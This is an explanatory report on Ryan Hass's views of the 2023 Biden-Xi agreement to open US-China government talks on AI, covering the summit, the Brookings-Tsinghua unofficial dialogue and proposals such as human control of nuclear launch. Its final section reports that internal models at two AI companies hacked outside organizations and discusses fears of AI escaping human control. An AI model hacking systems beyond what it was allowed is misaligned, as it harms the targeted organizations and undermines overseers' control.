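# Ryan Hass on the 2023 Biden-Xi agreement to open AI talks

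## What did Biden and Xi agree about AI at Woodside, and who is Ryan Hass?

On 15 November 2023, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping met at Filoli, a country estate in Woodside, California. Among other things, they agreed that their governments would hold their first official talks on artificial intelligence. Each side announced the agreement separately in its own words, and there is no joint text. The first meeting took place six months later, on 14 May 2024 in Geneva, according to China-US Focus (2024).

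Ryan Hass is a former White House official who directs the China Center at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Three weeks before the summit, he proposed a channel of this kind in *Is progress possible when Biden and Xi meet?* (2023). He later wrote about what the talks should cover and what could ruin them, twice with a co-author, and in 2026 he assessed how the Biden administration had handled them. After Xi's state visit to the United States in September 2026, China's foreign ministry announced a new China-US AI Dialogue, with the next exchange due in November, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

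### The summit and what came before it

In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, flew to Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims. The Biden administration had objected to the trip, and the Chinese military responded with its largest drills ever around the island (DePetris, 2023). China also broke off high-level military contacts, including regular meetings on avoiding accidents at sea and in the air, which had run since 1998, according to Gupta's *Biden-Xi Woodside Summit and the Slow Rehabilitation of US-PRC Ties* (2024). Cooperation against drug trafficking stopped the same month, according to China Briefing's *Xi-Biden Meeting*.

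Then, in October 2022, the Biden administration greatly widened its export controls on China, which restrict sales of advanced chips and the tools for making them. Developers need large numbers of these chips to train the biggest AI models, so the controls directly affect any talks about AI between the two countries. DePetris writes that Chinese officials condemned the controls as an attempt to stifle China's economy and undermine its rise.

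Biden and Xi met in Bali that November and tried to steady relations, but the improvement didn't last. In February 2023, a Chinese balloon that US officials identified as a spy craft drifted across the United States. Shambaugh (2023) writes in *Are Sino-American Relations Back on Track?* that the incident set back a planned series of government exchanges. According to Gupta, Xi refused to take a call from Biden right after the incident. So for a while the two nuclear powers had no working military channels and their presidents weren't speaking, even though their ships and aircraft routinely operate close to each other in the Western Pacific.

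The United States and China began repairing relations in May 2023, when Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, met Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, in Vienna. The US secretaries of state, treasury and commerce traveled to Beijing over the following months, and Wang came to Washington in late October. Both governments wanted to stabilize the relationship by keeping tensions from rising further, without settling the disputes behind them.

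AP's *Biden, Xi agree to curb illicit fentanyl, restart military dialogue* (2023) reports that the two presidents spent four hours together at Woodside, in meetings, over a working lunch and on a walk in the garden. Biden told the press afterwards that their discussions were among the most constructive and productive they had had (White House, *Remarks by President Biden in a Press Conference*, 2023). But they issued no joint statement, and ABC News's *Good Morning America* reported no progress on the most sensitive disputes, including Taiwan.

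The results therefore have to come from the readouts, the summaries that each government publishes of a diplomatic meeting. Each government chooses what to include, so differences between two readouts of the same meeting may reflect different priorities. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), the leaders welcomed the resumption of high-level military communication, two regular sets of defense talks, and telephone calls between theater commanders, the officers who run each side's forces in a region. They also set up a working group on counternarcotics. The American concern was fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, and especially the precursor chemicals from China used to make it.

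Much of this restored what the Chinese government had suspended in August 2022. Isaac Kardon, who wrote the military part of Huang, Kardon and Sheehan's *Three Takeaways From the Biden-Xi Meeting* (2023) for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, pointed out that none of the military channels was new. He says Chinese leaders habitually withhold defense contacts to show displeasure, then offer to restore them as a concession. The fentanyl deal involved a more visible trade. The day after the summit, the US Commerce Department removed a forensic institute belonging to China's police ministry from its trade blacklist. The department had listed the institute in 2020 over the surveillance of Uyghurs and other minorities, and Gupta stresses that those reasons had not changed.

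Unlike both of these, the AI talks were a new item on the agenda, and neither government is known to have made any concessions to get them. That made them easy to agree to, but it also meant neither side had much at stake in them.

The presidents agreed to talk about AI but came no closer to agreement on the chips it runs on. According to *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Xi complained that export controls, investment screening and sanctions seriously hurt China's legitimate interests, and he asked the United States to lift the sanctions. According to the White House, Biden said the United States would keep preventing its advanced technologies from being used against its own security, without unduly limiting trade.

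### Two accounts of the AI item

The White House devoted one sentence to AI, saying that the leaders "affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems" and to "improve AI safety through U.S.-China government talks". By this description, the talks are meant to reduce the dangers of advanced AI.

Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported the same agreement without stating its purpose. *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023) is two sentences long and records only that the presidents agreed to establish government talks on AI. The much longer readout from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs mentions AI in four places, always as a field for cooperation or dialogue. AI appears alongside climate change, alongside law enforcement and science, and, in the passage recording the agreement, alongside the working group on counternarcotics. The ministry never connects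 AI with risk or safety in the readout.

This difference may not be just a matter of house style, although Chinese readouts do tend to emphasize cooperation and give little detail. The two governments' paragraphs on climate change match almost word for word, and those on the military channels come close. Staff on both sides had evidently worked out common language for those items. They either didn't try to do the same for AI or didn't succeed.

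Graham Webster, a researcher at Stanford University, and Hass noticed the gap at the time. In *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* (2024), they compared the White House sentence with another Xinhua report, which listed "establishing a dialogue between governments on artificial intelligence" as one area of closer cooperation. They called the Chinese wording "more circumspect" and took it as a sign that people disagreed, both between and within the two countries, about which problem the talks were meant to address. That seems right, and it meant that an American official could go into the talks expecting to discuss only dangerous systems, while a Chinese official who had read the Chinese text could just as reasonably expect to discuss AI in general, including access to the chips.

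Biden added little in his remarks. He told reporters that the two sides would bring their experts together to discuss "risk and safety issues associated with artificial intelligence", then took questions mostly on fentanyl, Taiwan and Gaza, according to Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI ‘risk and safety’ talks with China*.

Some people had hoped for more. A few days before the summit, the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that the presidents were about to pledge a ban on AI in autonomous weapons and in the control of nuclear warheads. Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense were doubtful because neither government had shown any sign of accepting a binding limit on its own use of AI, and the presidents made no such pledge. The idea still appears in later accounts. Gupta writes that the presidents agreed to convene a working group on AI and national security, which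 would set rules to keep unsupervised AI away from the command of nuclear and other critical weapons. Neither readout mentions this. A year later, in Lima, Biden and Xi did affirm human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

At Woodside, Biden and Xi left almost all the practical details open: the agenda, the seniority of the officials, the timing and who would lead each delegation. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy and wrote the AI part of the commentary by Huang and colleagues, called the result "a modest deliverable", using diplomats' word for something concrete to announce after a meeting. He noted that neither the form nor the substance of the talks was clear.

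It was unclear which agency would lead the talks for China. The Cyberspace Administration of China had written most of the country's AI rules and was the lead author of the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi had announced that autumn. But the Ministry of Science and Technology had led the Chinese delegation to the AI Safety Summit in Britain at the start of November. Sheehan warned that the two bodies had different capabilities and concerns, so American negotiators would need to know which one they were facing. He also advised them not to aim mainly for binding agreements, because he thought each country's domestic rules would constrain its AI developers more than any treaty. He thought the two governments should start by learning how each other's rules worked and comparing good practice.

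"Modest" is a fair description of a promise to talk with no date attached. But Sheehan thought the timing was good, because officials and scientists in both countries were still working out how to regulate AI, and talks might influence their decisions.

### Ryan Hass

Hass spent about fifteen years as a US diplomat, much of it working on China and its neighbors. His CV, Brookings' *Ryan Hass* (2025), lists the embassy in Seoul, the State Department's Taiwan office, two years of Mandarin study, and then the political section of the embassy in Beijing from 2009 to 2012. His reporting from Beijing won an award that the State Department gives each year for the greatest impact on US foreign policy.

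From 2013 to 2017, Hass was director for China, Taiwan and Mongolia on the staff of the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates foreign and defense policy. He advised President Barack Obama and made sure government departments carried out the policy, according to his Brookings biography, *Ryan Hass*. He joined the delegations for Obama's state visit to Beijing in 2014 and Xi's to Washington in 2015. He therefore writes about the AI talks with firsthand knowledge of what happens after two presidents announce that their officials will discuss something, and of how much the outcome depends on routine preparation beforehand.

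Hass joined Brookings in 2017 and became director of its China Center in July 2023, four months before Woodside. He is also a senior advisor to McLarty Associates and the Scowcroft Group, two consultancies that help companies with international business. Such firms generally do better when US-China relations are calm. This is relevant when weighing his case for calmer relations, but it isn't evidence against it.

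(Richard Haass, with two a's, is someone else: a veteran US diplomat and former president of the Council on Foreign Relations. The confusion is easy to fall into, because he too has called for regular US-China talks, as reported by Nurmamat (2026), in *US-China talks need to be ‘institutionalised’ to ease tensions in AI era*.)

Hass's knowledge of AI diplomacy comes from unofficial talks. Diplomats call official talks between governments Track I, and talks between experts and former officials who hold no government post Track II. Because nothing said in a Track II meeting commits a government, participants can try out an idea on the other side, and both governments can disown it if it goes badly. Hass's Brookings colleague R. David Edelman, also a former official, says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that governments have "total deniability" and that officials rarely have time for such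 long explorations themselves. Hass says in the same conversation that he has met plenty of skepticism about Track II, both in government and since leaving it.

The relevant Track II channel is the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue on AI in national security, which Brookings has run since October 2019 with the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Chris Meserole, who helped start it while at Brookings, explained in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025) that talk of an AI arms race was growing in both capitals. Trust was very low and the two sides hardly communicated about AI, so each might misread what the other was building. He and his colleagues chose to start with two countries because, as they understood the history of nuclear nonproliferation, useful norms had begun between two powers and spread from there.

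By January 2025 the two teams had met eleven times, in third countries or, during the pandemic, by video. The participants had agreed, among other things, that humans must keep control of nuclear launch decisions. By then, Colin Kahl, a former under secretary of defense in the Biden administration, was leading the American delegation. Hass took part and chaired public discussion of the work, and by 2026 he had seven years' experience with the talks.

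Hass is well informed about the Woodside agreement, but he also has a stake in it. His own institution had been holding unofficial talks for four years when the presidents endorsed official ones, so it would be surprising if he opposed the idea. His criticisms of how governments carried it out are harder to attribute to that stake.

### Where Hass discusses the AI talks

- 25 October 2023: *Is progress possible when Biden and Xi meet?*, by Hass alone. He proposes a channel on AI governance and safety as one of several aims for the summit.
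- 10 January 2024: *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue*, with Graham Webster, on what the new talks should take up and what they should avoid.
- 5 April 2024: *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, with Colin Kahl, on what the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue could offer the official talks, then a few weeks away.
- 10 January 2025: *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations Between the United States and China?*, a webinar with American and Chinese members of that dialogue. Hass moderates, and most of the views are the panelists'.
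- May 2026: *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*, a written interview before President Donald Trump's summit with Xi in Beijing. Hass asks the questions, and the answers belong to Kyle Chan, a fellow at the China Center.
- 1 July 2026: *From Geneva: AI, security, and US-China dialogue*, a podcast conversation with R. David Edelman in which Hass looks back on the Biden administration's attempt.

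## What did Hass think the summit could achieve, and why did he want relations stabilized?

Hass published *Is progress possible when Biden and Xi meet?* on 25 October 2023, the day before Wang Yi began three days of meetings in Washington. The essay mostly gives advice on how to get something useful out of a summit between two governments that expected to agree on very little, and it discusses AI in two sentences.

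### Why relations had steadied

Hass saw three reasons why relations had stopped getting worse, at least on the surface. Neither government had false hopes of a breakthrough. Both leaders, each for his own reasons, wanted to hold tensions at their current level. And their advisers had been consulting intensively since June to prepare for the meeting.

Hass had explained why each leader wanted stable relations that August in a podcast interview, Brookings' *What's the best case scenario for US-China relations?* (2023). He didn't see the recent visits as a thaw. He thought Xi faced a "thicket of challenges" and wanted to slow Western pressure on China, while Biden wanted to show before the 2024 election that he could manage a difficult relationship competently.

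More frequent contact had also revived some useful habits. Each government now told the other privately before taking a step the other would see as unfriendly, and explained the step's limits. The two sides had opened channels on export controls and commercial disputes, and were again coordinating on crises such as the war between Israel and Hamas. But Hass warned that none of the serious disputes had shrunk. He called this a period of "communication without concessions". It could easily end, as had the calm after Bali, which he had cited as a precedent in August.

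Hass wanted to try again to stabilize relations partly because he didn't expect the technology dispute to end soon. In the August interview he described a lunch with a Chinese counterpart, who told him that the United States had about 1,300 sanctions on Chinese entities and individuals, 700 of them from the Biden years. The counterpart concluded that Biden's soothing words were insincere and that the United States meant to hobble China's rise. Hass disagreed, but he thought Americans should take this view seriously. He expected the United States to stay on its course and China to keep rejecting it.

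If that's right, the friction is more or less permanent, and the practical question is whether the two governments can manage it well enough to cooperate on anything. In the October essay, Hass wrote that steadier relations would benefit the United States by lowering the risk of an unintended crisis and bringing more Chinese help with global problems. Neither benefit requires Chinese leaders to think better of the United States, and Hass assumed they wouldn't. He wrote that Xi's view of American intentions remained "quite dim".

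### Form for substance

Hass suggested an old diplomatic exchange, "trading form for substance", to get beyond talks in which neither side made concessions. Xi would get the form. Hass thought Chinese officials wanted pictures of Biden treating Xi with dignity and respect, which would take a short walk, a shared meal or a private conversation rather than just a handshake in front of flags in a hotel conference room. The pictures mattered because the Chinese economy was softening and many people in Beijing saw better relations with Washington as key to dealing with America's allies.

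In return, Washington would get concrete steps, starting with fentanyl, which Hass described as the leading cause of death for Americans aged 18 to 45. He credited China with banning fentanyl in 2019, after President Donald Trump lobbied for it. But a handful of Chinese companies had since designed precursor chemicals that the ban didn't cover, and these were reaching drug cartels in Mexico. Hass wanted Biden and Xi to order their law enforcement agencies to act against this trade. He said Washington might have to take the Chinese police ministry's forensic institute off its blacklist, and that Biden should be ready to do so.

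Both halves of this exchange took place at Woodside. *Implementing the Biden Administration's China Strategy* (Chivvis and Hsia, 2026), which draws on interviews with 33 former Biden officials, describes how carefully the White House prepared the courtesies. Staff found a photograph of a young Xi in front of the Golden Gate Bridge, which Biden showed him on his phone. Biden also invited people from Iowa who had hosted Xi in 1985. The two presidents had their meal and their walk. It is more likely that Hass knew from experience how people plan these meetings than that the White House was following his essay, because the two governments had been negotiating over the summit since late summer.

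But the pictures weren't enough to get China to agree to the fentanyl deal. A senior US commerce official later testified that China had been unwilling to cooperate until Washington delisted the institute, according to the South China Morning Post's *China ‘not willing’ to cooperate on fentanyl crisis until institute was removed*. The American negotiators told Chivvis and Hsia that their Chinese counterparts needed to show their superiors something in return for helping with what China regarded as an American drug problem. Before agreeing, the Americans asked intelligence analysts whether delisting the institute would affect human rights abuses in China, and the analysts concluded that the effect would be purely symbolic.

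Biden's team therefore thought it had traded a symbol for police action that could save lives. Several Republican senators, including JD Vance, called the decision "deeply misguided" and said it would embolden Xi (Senator Hagerty's office, *Hagerty, Blackburn, Britt, Vance Urge Biden Admin to Return China Lab*). Chivvis and Hsia report that the volume of precursors fell noticeably after the summit and that American fentanyl deaths slowed, although other things may have contributed to both. On that evidence it looks like a decent trade, but it did include a concession, as Hass had warned it might.

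It's also doubtful that Xi cared mainly about appearances. The National Interest's *The Joe Biden-Xi Jinping Summit* argues that Xi wanted Biden to repeat assurances that the Chinese government said Biden had given in Bali, including that the United States did not seek a new Cold War or intend to contain China. The White House did not mention these assurances in either of its readouts. Hass had partly anticipated this. He expected Xi to ask for reassurance about Taiwan, and advised Biden to restate privately the existing US policy of not supporting Taiwan's independence and opposing any unilateral change to the status quo. That would give Xi more than pictures without changing American policy.

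### AI as a minor item

Hass argued briefly that because the United States and China lead the world in AI, both would benefit from "a channel to exchange views on AI governance and safety". He didn't say who should take part, which dangers they should discuss or how anyone would know whether the channel was working. He then turned to contacts between students, scientists, artists and athletes, followed by more flights and simpler visas.

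He saw more room for cooperation on humanitarian work, where Biden and Xi could coordinate aid to Palestinians, grain shipments through the Black Sea, and reconstruction in Ukraine and Gaza. He similarly told the Associated Press that week that Wang's visit might lead to joint efforts to keep the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East from spreading (Tang and Lee, 2023, *U.S. and China seek to ease tensions ahead of possible Biden-Xi summit*).

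This order of priorities made sense in October 2023, when fentanyl was killing Americans in large numbers and AI was a newer worry with no agreed agenda. But in Hass's terms, a channel for exchanging views on AI was more of the communication without concessions that had already calmed relations. He gave no reason to expect it to produce substantive results.

Hass seems to have said little about the AI item right after the summit. The China Center's 30 November newsletter (Brookings, 2023) lists two new pieces by him, one with Jude Blanchette on deterring a Chinese attack on Taiwan and one on claims that America is unreliable. He published his assessment of the AI item in the January 2024 article with Webster.

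### The engagement trap

Hass expected critics to say that Biden had walked into an "engagement trap", in which meetings take the place of action to protect Americans. He predicted that this analysis would be "loud and wrong".

Critics of engagement with China had been making their case for months. In June, Mike Gallagher, the Republican chairman of the House select committee on China, wrote a Wall Street Journal article against what he called zombie engagement. *Gallagher's Zombie Militarism* (Larison, 2023), a hostile reply, quotes his central claim: "We give up the farm simply to get to the negotiating table." Gallagher (2023) says two of Obama's efforts with Xi failed. Obama had dealt with Xi in the hope that he wouldn't militarize new islands in the South China Sea, and in 2015 had announced an agreement that was supposed to slow Chinese cyberattacks on American companies. Hass was working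 on China in Obama's White House at the time, so the criticism also covers his own work there.

Hass's main reply was that the United States was adding pressure while it talked, by tightening its alliances in Asia and Europe and strengthening export controls, investment restrictions and military deterrence. This was broadly true by October, but it hadn't been true all year. Martina (2023), in *Why the US delayed China sanctions after shooting down a spy balloon*, cited four sources and internal emails in reporting for Reuters that the State Department held back sanctions and export controls after the balloon incident to limit the damage to relations. The delayed measures included controls aimed at the telecoms company Huawei and sanctions over the abuse of Uyghurs, according to a letter published by the House Foreign Affairs Committee. So the critics had a recent example of the trap. But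 the administration issued a second round of technology controls that autumn, as the summit approached.

Some critics accepted that the pressure was real but still objected. Gallagher and Pottinger, writing later in *Foreign Affairs*, credited Biden with strengthening alliances and restricting China's access to critical technology. They thought he was wasting these gains on a short-term thaw and "emphasizing processes over outcomes". They also expected the approach to "yield little cooperation from Chinese leaders", as quoted in the South China Morning Post's *US policy on China must pivot to cold-war stance from managing competition*. Hass's point about continued pressure doesn't answer this objection, because it shows that Washington wasn't giving up much by talking but leaves open whether it was getting anything.

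Continued pressure might even have made concessions less likely. If new controls are coming whatever Beijing does, Chinese officials have less reason to concede anything for the sake of good relations. The evidence on this is mixed. Chivvis and Hsia found that Beijing reacted mildly to new American technology and investment restrictions in 2023 and 2024, once Sullivan and Wang were talking regularly. That supports Hass, though, as they acknowledge, much of their evidence comes from officials with a record to defend. But they also report that pressure closed a channel in July 2024, when China's foreign ministry suspended nuclear arms talks in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan.

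The fentanyl deal can support either side of the argument. China acted when the United States lifted a restriction, which suggests that pressure alone hadn't been working. But Washington only had that restriction to trade because the Trump administration had imposed it. I think Hass would reply that pressure makes talks fairly safe for the United States, but that it must be willing to trade some of that pressure away to get anything from them.

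David Stilwell, who was the State Department's top official for East Asia under Trump, made probably the hardest criticism to answer. He told the Washington Examiner, in *Low expectations, few outcomes* (2023), that in its relations with China the United States had been "asking for things that don't really mean much". He wondered whether Washington had made concessions just to get the Chinese military to talk, and said China had already let an earlier fentanyl deal fail.

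The military channels are his best example, because Beijing had cut them off during the kind of crisis they are meant for. One of Hass's two reasons for wanting stable relations was to reduce the risk of an accidental crisis, and a channel that one side closes whenever tensions rise does little to reduce that risk. Matthew Goodman, a former Obama official, told the same newspaper that the summit had produced useful results on military contacts and fentanyl "without the U.S. having to concede much". He may be right, but Stilwell could reply that Beijing can easily break promises it made in return for so little.

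Hass also argued that the United States was still much stronger than China and "can afford magnanimity". He wrote that slowing China down was not Washington's task, which fits poorly with his citing tighter export controls as evidence of American resolve. American strength means that the United States can survive a disappointing summit, but it isn't a reason to expect a good one.

His last argument was that 73% of Americans supported high-level diplomatic talks with China. The figure comes from National Security Action's *American Public Opinion on U.S.-China Policy* (2023), a survey of more than 1,200 registered voters. National Security Action and its partner, Foreign Policy for America, used the survey partly to find out which messages about China, including criticisms of Trump, appealed to voters. Foreign Policy for America is also an advocacy group that publicly praised the summit. The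 result still holds up, because 83% favored diplomatic talks with China in a separate poll that September, described in the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Favor US Leaders Opening Talks with Most Adversaries*. But people can support talks without expecting them to achieve much, so the polls ease a political concern without rebutting Stilwell's objection.

The Washington Times (2023) reported the day after the summit that critics of the AI talks mostly warned that China couldn't be trusted to keep a deal. That objection has little relevance to Hass's proposal, because an exchange of views contains no promise for China to break. Stilwell's complaint is much more relevant to the AI talks.

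### Another Brookings view, two months later

In January 2024, the same week that Hass and Webster published their roadmap, Brookings published a less hopeful essay about the relationship as a whole, *The US-China relationship in 2024 is stabilized but precarious* (2024). Hass didn't write it. The author was probably his colleague Patricia Kim, who, the day after the summit, had made a similar argument in Brookings' *Will positive momentum from the Biden-Xi meeting last?* (2023).

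The author agreed with Hass that low expectations on both sides helped keep relations calm, but also saw a drawback. Neither government had much incentive to try anything ambitious, so both leaders would have little to show skeptics at home who questioned the talks' purpose. Chinese officials still saw military dialogue and drug enforcement as American requests that mainly benefited Washington, and would be tempted to drop them at the next crisis. They also showed little interest in working with the United States on Ukraine, Gaza or North Korea, which made the crisis coordination Hass had hoped for in October less likely.

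Hass thought AI might be "a more promising avenue of cooperation", perhaps starting with talks on keeping it out of the systems that control nuclear weapons. But the technology and binding agreements were both sensitive, and he wasn't sure that AI could be a bright spot either.

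## What did Hass want the AI talks to cover?

Hass and Graham Webster published their roadmap on 10 January 2024, when the two governments had neither a date nor an agenda for the talks. Hass and Webster's first worry was that "AI" could mean too many things in conversations between Americans and Chinese, including self-driving cars, autonomous weapons, face-swapping apps, ChatGPT and "a potential robot apocalypse". Officials who tried to discuss all of that at once would probably end up repeating old complaints. Hass and Webster advised them to pick a few concrete problems where both countries could reduce a risk or gain something, and to get some early results so that both governments would think the channel worth keeping.

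Hass returned to the subject with Colin Kahl on 5 April 2024, a few weeks before the Geneva meeting. They kept the military items, added several newer dangers, and drew on lessons from nine rounds of unofficial talks in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue.

### Testing military AI

Webster and Hass thought military AI was probably the hardest subject for the two governments to discuss. They proposed that the governments work toward common expectations for how rigorously a military should test an AI system before using it in the field. They saw no point in asking either side to give up military AI, because both militaries already rely on it for aircraft autopilots, target recognition and intelligence analysis.

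This looks attainable because no military wants a weapon that malfunctions, so each has its own reasons to test. But each may suspect the other of skipping the tests. Chris Meserole, who helped start the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, said in the January 2025 Brookings webinar that if both sides believe their rival doesn't understand how AI can fail and is rushing ahead anyway, both are tempted to cut corners too. In the early rounds, the two teams therefore exchanged memos on how they thought AI systems could go wrong. Meserole thought these memos were among the most useful things they did, because they undercut the argument that the other side was oblivious. An official exchange on testing could do the same for the two militaries, although Webster and Hass didn't say how either would find out whether the other was doing the tests.

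Hass and Kahl worried more about unintended escalation, in which an AI system does something its commanders didn't intend and the other side responds as if it were a deliberate attack. They wanted officials to discuss how to keep enough human judgment in the use of these systems to prevent that.

### Data, deepfakes and attacks by third parties

Webster and Hass also wanted the talks to produce something useful to both countries, and suggested sharing data on climate risks and disease. The most valuable data, such as satellite observations and human genomes, is also the data that security officials least want a rival to have. China's Data Security Law is aimed largely at such risks, and American legislators have similar worries. But companies already use techniques that let a developer train a model on personal data without seeing it. Webster and Hass proposed that experts from both countries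 develop data-sharing standards, for both governments to vet, in a few fields where security concerns were blocking cooperation.

That is probably the most ambitious item in the roadmap. The technique may exist, but governments that trust each other very little would have to trust it with data they regard as a security risk.

Labels for AI-generated media are an easier topic because both governments already wanted them. A label that only one country uses won't do much good when videos cross borders, so Webster and Hass suggested that experts work with companies and international standards bodies to make the two countries' systems as compatible as possible. The governments would need to agree on how to mark AI-generated media, but not on what people may say online.

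Labels do little about a government that spreads fakes on purpose, since it can leave the label off. Hass and Kahl took up this problem in April, asking how the two governments could establish who had made a deepfake that interfered in an election and why, what limits states should accept on their own use of AI in information campaigns, and which channel officials should use when a fake from one country starts circulating in the other. They offered no answers, but the last question is practical. If a fake video of an American candidate appeared to come from China a week before an election, officials in Washington would need someone in Beijing to ask about it.

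Hass and Kahl also wanted the talks to cover AI-enabled cyberattacks on hospitals, dams, water treatment plants, power grids and air traffic control, and the use of AI to develop and release a dangerous pathogen. They chose these threats because both countries are vulnerable to them. That reasoning is stronger for attacks by criminals and terrorists, whom both governments want to stop, than for cyberattacks by the governments themselves, because each would then be bargaining over its own capabilities. Hass and Kahl didn't distinguish between the two cases.

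These suggestions have held up better than most of the others. In the July 2026 Brookings podcast, Hass named cyber threats and attacks on critical infrastructure as the issues that seemed to interest the two governments most. R. David Edelman added bioterrorism, which he said Chinese contacts had raised, but he wasn't sure Trump and Xi could discuss anything so sensitive.

### What the unofficial talks had agreed

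Hass and Kahl reported three shared understandings from the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue. AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law, including the duties to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm. Humans should oversee or control these weapons. Humans must also keep control of the final decision to use nuclear weapons and take responsibility for it.

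The Chinese team published its own account a day later through Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024) describes agreement on the dangers of unpredictable AI, biased algorithms and misuse by hackers and terrorists, but doesn't mention the nuclear principle. The Chinese participants may simply have been more cautious in print, since Kahl described the principle as an area of agreement at the 2025 webinar and none of the three Chinese panelists objected.

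All of this is very general, and two sides can easily agree that humans should control weapons while meaning different things by "control". The teams had noticed this problem early and decided to compile a glossary. Tsinghua's experts proposed 64 terms and the Americans 42, and they settled on 25 to interpret together. At their ninth meeting, in Munich on 18 February 2024, they discussed the first six: lethality, human-machine interaction, autonomy and automation (treated as one entry), weapons systems, autonomous weapons systems and unmanned systems. They compared definitions published by their own governments' agencies to find out where the meanings differed, and didn't try to write common ones.

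The two halves of the glossary, published that August, define autonomous weapons differently, which shows why this was worth doing. The American half, Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), uses the Pentagon's definition, which covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, even if the operator can override it. The Chinese half, Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), follows a Chinese government paper that divides autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon must have at least five traits, including that no human controls it at any point in its mission and nobody can stop it once it has started.

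A drone that chose its own targets but had an off switch would therefore be an autonomous weapon to the Americans but fall outside the category the Chinese government wants to prohibit. If Biden and Xi had announced a ban on autonomous weapons at Woodside, as the South China Morning Post had predicted, they might have understood the ban differently.

The two teams also defined "meaningful human control" differently. The Chinese experts noted that it was not an official military term, and took it to mean that a person confirms critical steps such as verifying the target and carrying out the strike. The American definition also requires that the person has enough information to judge whether the strike is lawful, and that the military has properly tested the weapon and trained its operators. So a soldier who approved every target on a screen but knew little about them might satisfy the Chinese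 definition but not the American one.

Xiao Qian, who helped run the dialogue at Tsinghua, said at the webinar that her team was encouraged by the five main nuclear powers, which published a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2022 after ten years of difficult discussions.

The teams also played through imagined crises. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, wrote scenarios in which an AI system caused an accident. She didn't say whose system it was, which made it harder for anyone to defend a national position. When the teams met in person, she sometimes put Americans and Chinese on the same side.

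### Can unofficial talks help official ones?

Hass and Kahl expected the official and unofficial talks to inform each other. The experts in the unofficial talks had worked quietly for years, partly to give their governments the confidence to discuss these questions directly. Once officials took over, the experts would keep looking for topics ready for negotiation and publish material such as the glossary. Hass and Kahl said much less about what officials would tell the experts.

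In the 2026 podcast, Hass asked Edelman about skeptics' doubts that people outside government can achieve much through unofficial talks. Edelman said that such talks offer deniability and that participants have time that officials lack. He also cited a precedent, a United Nations group of experts on cybersecurity in which he had taken part for years. He conceded that participants have no better access than officials do, but hoped that they could contribute better ideas.

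That explains why a government might find such talks useful, but it doesn't show whether this one did. Kahl's best evidence is that Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should control nuclear launch decisions, after participants in the dialogue had agreed on the same principle. The order of events suggests that the dialogue had some influence, but the idea was already circulating elsewhere. It seems more likely that the dialogue made the principle easier to propose, because the Americans knew that well-connected Chinese experts, including retired military officers, had already discussed it without walking out.

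### The nuclear proposal

Webster and Hass proposed the nuclear understanding as an early win. Each government would agree that only humans should ever decide to launch nuclear weapons. Neither would have to give up any warheads, and both could still use AI to detect incoming missiles, sort intelligence and plan strikes, as long as a person made the final choice.

Matt Sheehan, the Carnegie researcher who had called the Woodside agreement a modest deliverable, suggested the same pledge in Axios' *What U.S.–China cooperation on AI could look like* (2024). He called it "not a huge sacrifice" but "meaningful symbolism". Few leaders would want a machine to be able to start a nuclear war without asking them. A government would be tempted to automate mainly if it feared that a surprise attack could kill its leaders before they could order a response. Such a government would give up more by agreeing,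 and its rival would have more reason to want the pledge.

It would be very hard to check whether either side was keeping the promise. Inspectors can count missiles, but for this they would need to examine the software and procedures each country uses to command its nuclear forces, which are among its most closely guarded secrets. Engineers could change the software after the inspectors left. And the person in charge may have little real control if an AI system reports an attack and recommends a response, and the president has only a few minutes to decide.

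At the 2025 webinar, Lu Chuanying, a Chinese member of the dialogue, described a similar problem in cyberspace. Governments had spent years on norms of responsible behavior, but compliance was hard to verify, so they ended up accusing each other of breaking them. The nuclear pledge may be less likely to be broken in peacetime, since neither side has much to gain from doing so. But it can't give either government much confidence about what the other would do in a war.

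Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had since agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This covers far more decisions than the nuclear pledge, but requiring humans to be involved in a decision is weaker than requiring them to make it. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

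### The missing subject: losing control of AI

Most of the dangers in Hass's two joint articles come from people misusing AI or deploying it carelessly. The articles contain very little about advanced models that might act against their developers' intentions and that nobody could stop. Webster and Hass mentioned the fear that such systems "will be our doom", but didn't put it on their agenda, and they advised officials to set aside "nebulous concerns". This is a large omission because the White House had said the talks were about the risks of advanced AI.

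In *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026), Adam Conner, Damian Murphy and Jonathan Fritz urged the two governments to start discussing ways to moderate the speed of AI development. They wanted that subject at the center of the talks planned for September 2026. They pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed in July that internal models had hacked outside organizations. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had also signed a letter warning that AI could advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it.

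They proposed that the two governments set up a hotline for urgent safety concerns, define what kind of threat would justify slowing down, and hold regular working group meetings on the subject. They also wanted both countries to commit to publishing their research on keeping AI under control, and wanted the two presidents to issue a joint statement.

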